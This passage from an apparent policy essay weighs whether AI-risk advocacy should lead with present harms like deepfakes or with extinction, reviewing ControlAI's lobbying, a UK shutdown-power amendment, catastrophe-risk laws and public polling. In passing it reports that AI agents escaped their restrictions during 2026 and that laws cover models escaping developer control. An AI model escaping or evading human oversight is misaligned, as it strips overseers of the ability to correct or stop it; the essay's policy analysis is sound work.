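An agreement is likely to last longer when a measure that serves one purpose can serve the other with little extra effort. Examples include a legal power to demand a company's internal safety records and protection for employees who report that managers ignored a warning. An inspector with the power to read xAI's internal warnings about sexual images could also use it to read the company's warnings about hacking. The two researchers could campaign together for that power for years, even if they disagreed about which files the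 inspector should open first.

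## What do lawmakers act on?

Inspectors can read a company's internal warnings only if a legislature gives them that power. People who study advanced AI often hear that legislators won't act on a disaster that has never happened, so a group that ignores deepfakes will have no influence on policy. The British campaign group ControlAI has lobbied politicians in the same country about both deepfakes and disasters from advanced AI, so its experience is a partial test of this claim.

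### From deepfakes to extinction

ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. According to its *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators publicly endorsed the group's proposal to ban deepfakes across the whole supply chain. ControlAI also wrote draft bills for Britain and the United States and formed a coalition, mostly of organisations outside the field of AI risk.

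In January 2024, Connor Leahy, who now directs ControlAI's work in the United States, ran the AI safety company Conjecture and doubted that humanity had ten years left to bring AI under control. Although he feared extinction, he told TIME in the interview *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes* that regulating deepfakes was a good first step because nearly everyone could agree that they were bad.

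He also thought the two problems had the same structure. In his view, punishing the people who misuse a deepfake tool isn't enough, and the law must also reach those who build, distribute and host it. A legislature that learned to hold developers liable for deepfakes would be better prepared to hold them responsible for AGI. He was also calling for an international cap on the computing power used to train AI, so he didn't offer deepfake law as a substitute.

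In December 2024 ControlAI began contacting British legislators about the risk of extinction from AI. Its staff brief politicians individually, then ask them to sign a statement. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have called this risk a global priority. They add that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. ControlAI now declines to support policies that don't deal with extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres, according to its page about its American work.

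### What 125 signatures are worth

The most detailed evaluation of the second campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Roughly three staff did this work.

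Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on the evaluators' draft. The evaluators declare all this as an obvious potential conflict of interest. Their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI's reports, website and staff.

They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. The table includes the three that most resemble it in asking national politicians to support a specific demand. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, using the midpoint of each staff range.

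| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Months | Staff working on parliament | Signatures a month | Signatures a month per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 | 16 | about 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 3–5 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 66 | 1–2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 9.8 | 0.7 |

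ControlAI gained commitments quickly for its size, though Zero Hour did almost as well per member of staff. The evaluators reasonably argue that ControlAI had the hardest task, because the other campaigns took up causes that politicians already recognised. But the commitments differ too much for a comparison of rates to be very informative. Most of the Big Ask's signatures were on an early day motion, which is little more than a list of names, yet that campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

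The conversion rate is also less impressive than it looks, because a politician who accepts a meeting about superintelligence is probably more open to the subject than one who ignores the email, and the evaluation doesn't give the number who ignored it. A signature doesn't necessarily express a belief about extinction, either. The statement reports that other people have called the risk of extinction a priority, and someone who mainly wanted stricter rules on chatbots could sign it without much discomfort.

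A better comparison is with ControlAI's earlier campaign on deepfakes, which gained 64 supporters in about seven months, or roughly nine a month. The extinction campaign gained about eight a month. This small gap means little, because the two campaigns made different requests and ControlAI hasn't published the staffing of the deepfake campaign. Still, if politicians refused to discuss extinction, the extinction campaign should have gone far worse than the deepfake one.

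The evaluators write that ControlAI started its extinction campaign with no parliamentary contacts, but only months earlier it had announced that 64 legislators supported its deepfake campaign. The July 2024 general election removed many MPs, but it didn't affect peers or members of the devolved legislatures. If some of those 64 signed again, or introduced ControlAI to colleagues, the deepfake campaign helped the extinction campaign, much as Leahy had hoped. ControlAI could settle this by publishing how many names appear on both lists.

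Nobody has properly tested whether lawmakers respond better to a direct case about extinction or to one that starts with present harms. A group could randomly assign legislators to a briefing on deepfakes, extinction or both, ask each for a commitment of similar difficulty, and then track their votes. Without a test like this, the signatures show only that the direct approach can work with dozens of politicians, not that it works better.

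In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) wrote that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and that its work had led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI now says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. In the summer, the Labour MP Alex Sobel still described the British list as "over 125 parliamentarians", so it seems to have grown little since May.

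### Is it evasive to lead with present harms?

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current strategy, argues that most politicians had never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence. In his view, persuading them to care was the easiest step once somebody explained the danger, and it was much harder to get their attention and find something useful for them to do. He thinks the usual advice about lawmakers was wrong from the start. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not consider extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and some recommended talking about current issues instead.

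He also thinks that people at policy organisations who believe AI could cause extinction are being dishonest if they don't make that abundantly clear. In his view, many organisations have avoided the subject to seem respectable and told themselves this was good strategy. He counts ControlAI's own past, including its deepfake campaign, among the examples.

One critic thought that the 35 signatures gathered by then, out of 650 MPs, were weak evidence that the strategy worked. He picked five of the signatories at random and searched for their public statements. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing about AI or remarks on deepfakes, Grok and the environmental effects of data centres. Five is a tiny sample, but anyone could extend the search to all 35. He also pointed to a motion on the harm that chatbots do to children and vulnerable adults,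 which 33 MPs had signed. Present harms had therefore drawn about as many MPs' signatures as superintelligence had, apparently without a comparable campaign.

Another reply was that a politician loses almost nothing by making a vague statement, whereas a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money will meet organised opposition. To support such a law, a politician may need to be firmly convinced, and a short briefing may not be enough. Alfour answered that campaigners should ask for a series of public commitments, each harder than the last. This plan is sensible, though its value depends on the later commitments.

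Some critics disliked the deepfake campaign for almost the opposite reason. They thought it exaggerated the harm, and suspected that ControlAI's real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading, and pointed out that most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent whatever they think about extinction. Both sides therefore agree that a campaigner shouldn't use deepfakes as a pretext. The objection doesn't apply to someone who studies deepfakes out of concern for the victims, or who says openly that they hope to learn something about more dangerous systems.

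Alfour's charge is also weaker against researchers than against campaigners. The one MP whose speech the critic found had relied heavily on experiments in which AI models behaved in worrying ways. An organisation that tests models ran those experiments, and Alfour says such organisations avoid talking about extinction. The MP needed something concrete to say as well as somebody to explain the danger.

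### The shutdown power

ControlAI's most ambitious attempt to turn signatures into law was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government measure to protect essential services such as energy, water and health care. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, new clause 12, which Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs tabled in March 2026. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text.

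The clause would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk covered large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security and severe, large-scale harm to human life. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. Every six months the government would have had to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligent AI.

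A long power cut across several cities could have met that definition, which did not require a threat to humanity's survival. The clause would therefore have been useful even to people who thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

The Commons debated new clause 12 with many others on 16 June but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that reached a vote that day, all defeated, and the clause is not among them. The bill then went to the Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* notes ControlAI's support.

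The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reposts a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. This is a good argument against expecting one country to prevent superintelligence, but it is less convincing when a system in a British data centre is disrupting British hospitals, because switching it off there might end the disruption.

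In the same week, Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of such systems and create powers to monitor work that might lead to them. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that offenders could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. It adds that private members' bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support this one but left open the possibility of narrower measures on national security.

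Those narrower measures followed within weeks. On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was considering how the cyber bill could protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for example by having organisations report near misses. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

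The bill was still not law in early December. The Commons had considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The government's amendment looks more like a modest proposal that had been before Parliament for months than like a shutdown power. Written evidence on the bill from PauseAI UK, published by UK Parliament, said that existing rules would record a new kind of AI failure as an ordinary incident, so nobody would notice a pattern. It recommended flagging such incidents and sending them to the AI Security Institute for analysis. An amendment debated in June would have required the technical details to reach the institute within 72 hours. PauseAI UK also campaigns about catastrophe, so a focus on extreme outcomes can produce modest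 proposals as well as drastic ones.

Neither group deserves all the credit for the government's change of mind. AI agents had escaped their restrictions during the year, Britain had a new prime minister, and the AI Security Institute had published worrying results of its own. ControlAI's supporters may have made ministers readier to respond, or ministers might have done the same without them. It seems clearer that the government chose a measure officials could add to an existing system for reporting cyber-attacks, and that it did so after incidents had occurred.

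### Laws against catastrophe and laws against deepfakes

Other countries have gone further than Britain. The table compares four sets of rules aimed at catastrophes with three aimed at deepfakes. An "operation" is a single calculation during training.

| Rules | Harm covered | Threshold | Date | What led to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | A vetoed bill, then an expert report |
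| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, much as in California | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | A stricter state bill, rewritten to resemble California's law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California | Large developers of frontier models | Signed July 2026, in force at the start of 2027 | The California and New York laws |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ operations | Published July 2025 | The EU's AI Act of 2024 and a panel of independent experts |
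| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes | A single image | Signed May 2025; platforms had a year to comply | Cases of teenage victims |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Making or requesting an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent | A single image | Passed June 2025; offence in force February 2026 | A peer's bill and victims' campaigns, then the Grok scandal |
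| EU ban on "nudification" tools | AI systems that make sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | Systems sold without adequate safeguards | In force December 2026 | The Grok scandal |

Legislators do sometimes act on disasters that haven't happened. Three American states and the European Union have adopted rules about catastrophic harm from AI, although no AI system had caused 50 deaths in a single incident when California passed its law, SB 53. That law covers only particular routes to catastrophic harm: help with making weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyber-attacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. People who study loss of control had been describing the last of these for years.

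Research had an unusually direct influence in California. After Governor Newsom vetoed the earlier catastrophe bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts led by Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended greater transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and SB 53 includes all three. The report's historical evidence came largely from tobacco, energy and the early internet, so its lessons came partly from studies of ordinary harms. This case supports focusing research on transformative and existential outcomes, but drawing evidence from a broader range of harms.

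The catastrophe laws require rather little of companies. California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. New York will require reports within 72 hours and has set the same maximum for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is stricter in one respect. It was the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

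The EU code is voluntary, but it describes how developers can meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its independent authors included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned about extinction. The code is broader than the American laws because it covers harmful manipulation, and its computing-power threshold is a tenth of California's. Developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, so any fixed threshold will let more dangerous models through each year unless somebody revises it.

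Under the Take It Down Act, publishing an intimate deepfake of an identifiable adult can bring two years in prison, and platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid complaint. The bill was signed eleven months after it was introduced, and only two members of the House of Representatives voted against it. California took about twenty months and two bills to get from its first attempt at a law on catastrophic AI risks to SB 53. A senator arguing for the deepfake bill could describe a 14-year-old whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, and no lobbyist wanted to defend that conduct. Supporters of the California bills had forecasts to cite, and some of the affected companies opposed the bills.

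Research also informed deepfake legislation. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published a review of intimate image abuse in 2022, and Parliament used it the following year as the basis for new offences of sharing such images. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, then introduced a private member's bill to criminalise making them. It didn't pass, but the government put a similar offence into the Data (Use and Access) Act. Even if Sobel's bill fails, ministers may later borrow parts of it, though they would be taking on AI companies rather than anonymous abusers.

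None of these laws does much to address the other problem. A small image tool will rarely come near 10²⁶ operations, and a developer could comply with every deepfake law while training a system that nobody could control. The EU ban on nudification tools comes closest to connecting the two problems because it makes the provider of an AI system responsible for its safeguards, which is roughly the principle Leahy wanted legislators to learn. It is still unknown whether they will apply it to more dangerous systems, and there is no evidence that ControlAI's campaign influenced the ban.

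### The bills in Congress

The US federal government has enacted a deepfake law but no law on catastrophic risk. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (early December 2026) describes three major proposals then before members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

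The proposals differ mainly in how much they require in advance. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Pinsent Masons reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce an outright ban on superintelligence, but thinks the ban is unlikely to progress because the Trump administration supports AI development.

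These drafts have already made some research more valuable. A regulator that can block a model needs to know which test results would justify doing so, how to inspect a model before release and what to do if a company disagrees. Researchers who work on controlling AI could answer such questions now, whether or not these bills become law. Researchers who study deepfakes could contribute to the liability provisions, since courts will have heard image abuse cases for years before they hear one about an AI agent that caused a disaster.

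### Access, law and readiness

A research group seeking influence might want politicians to meet its staff, a legislature to pass its proposals, or officials to have a good plan when something goes badly wrong. Its choice of subject affects each of these goals differently.

ControlAI has shown that politicians will meet people who talk about extinction, and a few politicians will go much further than signing a statement. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat and to prevent its development in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, has argued that a prohibition is in every state's interest. Ministers have been harder for ControlAI to reach. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI, compared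 with at least 530 about AI for companies and other supporters of the technology. A deepfake specialist might do better with justice ministers, who need help with offences they have already promised, though the evaluation has no figure for that.

Official bodies provide another route, but their remits can change suddenly. When the British government dropped bias from its AI institute's work in 2025 and renamed it the AI Security Institute, researchers studying hiring bias lost a possible audience that those studying loss of control kept. In a written answer that December, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that the institute's role was to build evidence on such risks. By October 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. Narayan also told Parliament that the government had been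 working with AI companies and Washington to keep its access to models before release. A group that chose to study bias to suit the institute's first remit would have seen the topic dropped within two years, which is a reason not to choose research topics solely by what officials currently want.

Legislators pass deepfake laws faster than laws on loss of control, with larger majorities and stronger penalties, and have passed them at the national level in both Britain and the United States. A researcher who wants to see a proposal enacted within three years should probably work on deepfakes. But many other people are drafting such laws, so one more may make little difference to whether they pass. Far fewer people could have written the provisions on loss of control in SB 53 or the EU code. A researcher who works on loss of control is less likely to see a strong law enacted, but may be more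 likely to have influenced it if one is.

A researcher on control has the clearest advantage in preparing for a crisis. Narayan told Parliament that the government was only taking its "first steps" towards a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. It would have helped the officials writing that plan a great deal if a researcher had already worked out who should be able to order a shutdown, how to contact a data centre securely and how often to rehearse. New clause 12 included provisions on all three, and ministers can still use the ideas although they rejected the clause.

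The British deepfake offence shows what such preparation can achieve. Parliament had passed it in June 2025, but ministers had not brought it into force when the Grok scandal broke that winter. They did so within weeks, in February, because the law had already been drafted and passed. If an AI system escaped human control, a government with a shutdown power already in law could act that day, instead of having to find the authority in existing emergency powers or ask Parliament for it while the system was still running.

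## What does the public trust and act on?

A minister who switches off a data centre that hospitals depend on will need the public to tolerate the disruption. Legislators are also more willing to take on powerful companies when voters ask them to. Researchers who concentrate on extinction might therefore struggle if the public cared only about jobs, children and electricity bills, even if a few politicians will listen to a direct case about extinction.

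Public support involves whether people believe a risk is real, how highly they rank it, whether they will do anything about it, and whether they trust the researchers who warn of it. None of these guarantees the others. A retired teacher might think AI will probably end humanity some day, but vote based on heating costs, never sign a petition, and distrust AI researchers because so many of them work for AI companies.

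### Belief

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Earlier that month, about two-thirds of respondents in another poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

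Other questions get much lower figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported 41 per cent concern about "a technology" ending the human race, but the question didn't specify AI.

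| Poll | Subject of the question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

These answers are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance can be concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival and still deny that extinction is likely. The case for studying control doesn't require extinction to be likely, so Quinnipiac's question is more useful to a research group. But "could potentially" is a weak phrase, and people can agree with it without having thought about the subject before the interviewer called.

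Public estimates of extinction risk also depend on the time frame. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a survey in which 9 per cent of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. In the same survey, 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in everyday life.

Some campaigners believe public concern is collapsing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 per cent to 36 per cent in two years. Seismic, which works on public awareness of AI risk, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

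Two of Seismic's own staff, Trippenbach and Scala, gave a different account with their co-authors in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wrote that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60 per cent, and cited Seismic's 2025 survey as an example. The interviews for that survey took place in June 2025, so the 67 per cent figure must come from an earlier survey. The fall might not be real unless both surveys asked the same question in the same countries, with the same possible answers.

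Two American polls on data centres show how much such details can change a result. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65 per cent of people opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). In a survey that ended the same month, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area. Another 30 per cent were neutral, and many of them would probably have chosen a side if required to. The 16-point gap between the polls is about half the size of the supposed collapse in concern about losing control.

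Other evidence makes a general collapse in concern improbable. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, and barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. GZERO Media (2026) reported that loss of human control was among the most common worries about AI in a June 2026 poll of several countries, and that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Concern in Europe could still have fallen while American concern rose, but the figures of 67 and 36 per cent are too weak to establish that.

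Argument can also change what people believe, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections with him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

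About 180 people attended the event, and 89 answered surveys both before and after it. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one.

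Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This is some evidence that people who haven't met the arguments find them persuasive, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker helped to write the study. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they didn't check later whether the change lasted or whether anybody acted on it. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it. These experiments are better evidence about belief because they had control groups, but they didn't measure action either.

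### Ranking

In Jain's survey, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, while only about 2 per cent thought it likely and included AI. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly seem to have had another reason, perhaps concern about their jobs.

There are sensible explanations for this seemingly absurd result. Voters had only two choices, and some may have named problems they thought a government could fix. Others may expect extinction a century from now. Some who tell a pollster that extinction is likely may not believe it the way they believe their rent will go up.

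Seismic's survey found that people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This low ranking is a problem for anyone who wants AI regulated, including people who work on bias in hiring, because officials can safely ignore a concern that nobody votes on. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public pays little attention to an issue, political elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome. On AI, those elites include companies with large lobbying budgets.

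### Two tests of messages

The most relevant evidence on action comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. In its preregistered randomised trial of March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score.

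The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the most effective one. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act. If the scale is relative, the scores rank the harms but do not show how much the choice of harm affected people's willingness to act. For example, a simple relative scale would give scores of 100 and 14 if reading about environmental harm raised the share of people who would act by 7 percentage points and reading about extinction raised it by 1. Increases of 35 points and 5 would give the same scores, even though a campaign could ignore the 6-point gap in the first case but not the 30-point gap in the second.

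Social Change Lab planned to measure behaviour as well as intentions. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed dividing participants into eight groups and measuring outcomes such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. In the completed trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Recording a real action makes the trial more informative than a poll, but the overall rate doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign.

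The number of participants also limits how precisely anyone can rank the harms. If the final trial kept eight groups of equal size, each had about 430 people. With about a quarter of them signing, a gap of up to six percentage points between two groups could easily arise by chance. The difference between the top and bottom of the index is probably more reliable than the order in the middle.

Social Change Lab wants a larger movement for AI safety. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it complained that the cause lacked a leader comparable to Martin Luther King or Greta Thunberg. It therefore had no obvious reason to want warnings about extinction to fail. However, its founder had worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and the Climate Emergency Fund is among its donors. It would be reassuring if researchers without these links to climate campaigning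 found the same environmental result, though the links don't make it wrong.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues instead asked 1,063 Americans to compare short messages from a list of 18, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four and chose the most and least compelling message in each set, so they saw every message three or four times on average. Among the themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

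The survey described the task as finding out which messages would make people most likely to act, but participants only chose between messages on a screen. The method also ranks some theme last even if people find all six compelling, or none of them. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can distort a theme's result. For example, a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality did so poorly that it pulled down the whole mental health theme. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that themes mattered more than wording.

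Trippenbach and colleagues are also advocates, working for Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They think AI could cause human extinction, and they recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to create demand for laws that would reduce AI's risks in general. The test supports this strategy, but the result is somewhat more believable because it goes against the message that people who fear extinction would most naturally use.

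Extinction was a weak message in both tests, which used different methods in different countries. Jobs came first in America but scored only 58 in Britain, where environmental harm came first. The American test didn't include environmental harm. Yet seven in ten British people were worried about AI's economic effects in May 2026, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest why such worry might not lead to action. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

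In one American result, messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than messages about inequality or mental health, which concern present harms. The weapons messages were especially popular with older people and Trump voters. A group focused on extreme outcomes would study such risks, including a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The result fits Quinnipiac's finding that 52 per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents. People may be put off less by the size of a disaster than by having to imagine a machine causing it.

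Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction is a weak message: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no link to their own experience. Their test didn't check any of these. Nuclear war counts against the first, because it also threatened everyone's life and huge numbers of people protested against it. They accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, affected public opinion, but reply that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. If they are right, unfamiliarity is a bigger obstacle than fear of death, and extinction could become a stronger message after more incidents like those of 2026. Both message tests took place before most of those incidents became public.

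### Campaigns against data centres

Local opposition to data centres is evidence of how people act when a decision affects them directly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centre projects in 2026, and that the number had more than doubled in the first three months of the year. It also reports that community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Daisy Maldonado, a first-time candidate for local office in Doña Ana County who campaigned against a $165 billion data centre, won her primary. Opponents complain about water and power bills, constant noise and spoiled landscapes.

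This opposition is consistent with the British trial, in which environmental harm came first. It also shows that people will act against AI companies when the harm is local and they have a way to stop it. But nobody offered these communities a similar way to act on extinction, so their campaigns aren't evidence that they would have ignored it. The groups also formed around particular projects, so they are weak evidence about people who live far from one.

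The founder's essay compares a march in London in February 2026 with opposition to data centres. It treats the march as a test of the extinction message because PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, helped to organise it. The march attracted around 300 people, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town in the same period collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended a data centre project.

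That comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes a minute, while going on a march takes most of a day. The march also drew equal numbers from PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on AI's existing harms, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. If about 150 people came for each, present harms drew no more people than extinction did. Both groups were asking for action on AI in general, whereas the people of the Pennsylvania town could stop a particular building. The difference in turnout may have depended more on whether people had a decision they could influence than on which harm they feared.

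Someone worried about extinction could join the campaigns against data centres, which advanced AI needs. This might slow AI a little if companies couldn't build elsewhere. But a company can often satisfy the neighbours by paying for its own power supply and using less water, which would leave its models just as dangerous. People who had campaigned about their bills would then have no reason to continue.

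### Trust in researchers

In surveys, more people distrust AI companies than trust them. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24 per cent had some or a lot. In Seismic's survey, 42 per cent of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans also have little confidence in either political party to manage AI.

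None of these polls covered independent researchers. People who distrust AI companies might trust these researchers more, or might distrust them too. Many people who warn about extinction have worked for AI companies or take money from donors who made their fortunes in technology. Voters may not distinguish a company executive from a nonprofit researcher who wants to restrain that executive.

Researchers could plausibly lose credibility by dismissing present harms, or by raising them mainly to get people to listen about extinction, but nobody seems to have tested either effect directly in an experiment. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI's negative effects in Seismic's survey, and people in its focus groups often talked about respect and about feeling replaceable. Someone who has just lost work to AI might reasonably stop listening to a researcher who calls unemployment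 a distraction. But the same person might respect a researcher who said plainly that extinction was worse.

Calling deepfakes a distraction passes judgement on what victims have been through. A group that focuses on transformative and existential outcomes can instead say that it leaves deepfakes to people who know more about them.

Using a present harm to draw people towards concern about superintelligence has a different problem. A parent who joins a campaign for safer chatbots and later discovers that its organisers care mostly about superintelligence may feel used, or may not mind as long as the chatbots become safer. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy openly, under their own names, but most people who see a campaign's advertisements won't have read the paper.

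An experiment could answer much of this at a modest cost. Researchers could randomly give people one of four versions of an interview with the same AI researcher:

- The researcher talks only about extinction.
- The researcher talks about extinction and calls deepfakes a distraction.
- The researcher talks about extinction and says that deepfakes matter in their own right.
- The researcher talks about deepfakes, and a note at the end reveals that the researcher's main concern is extinction.

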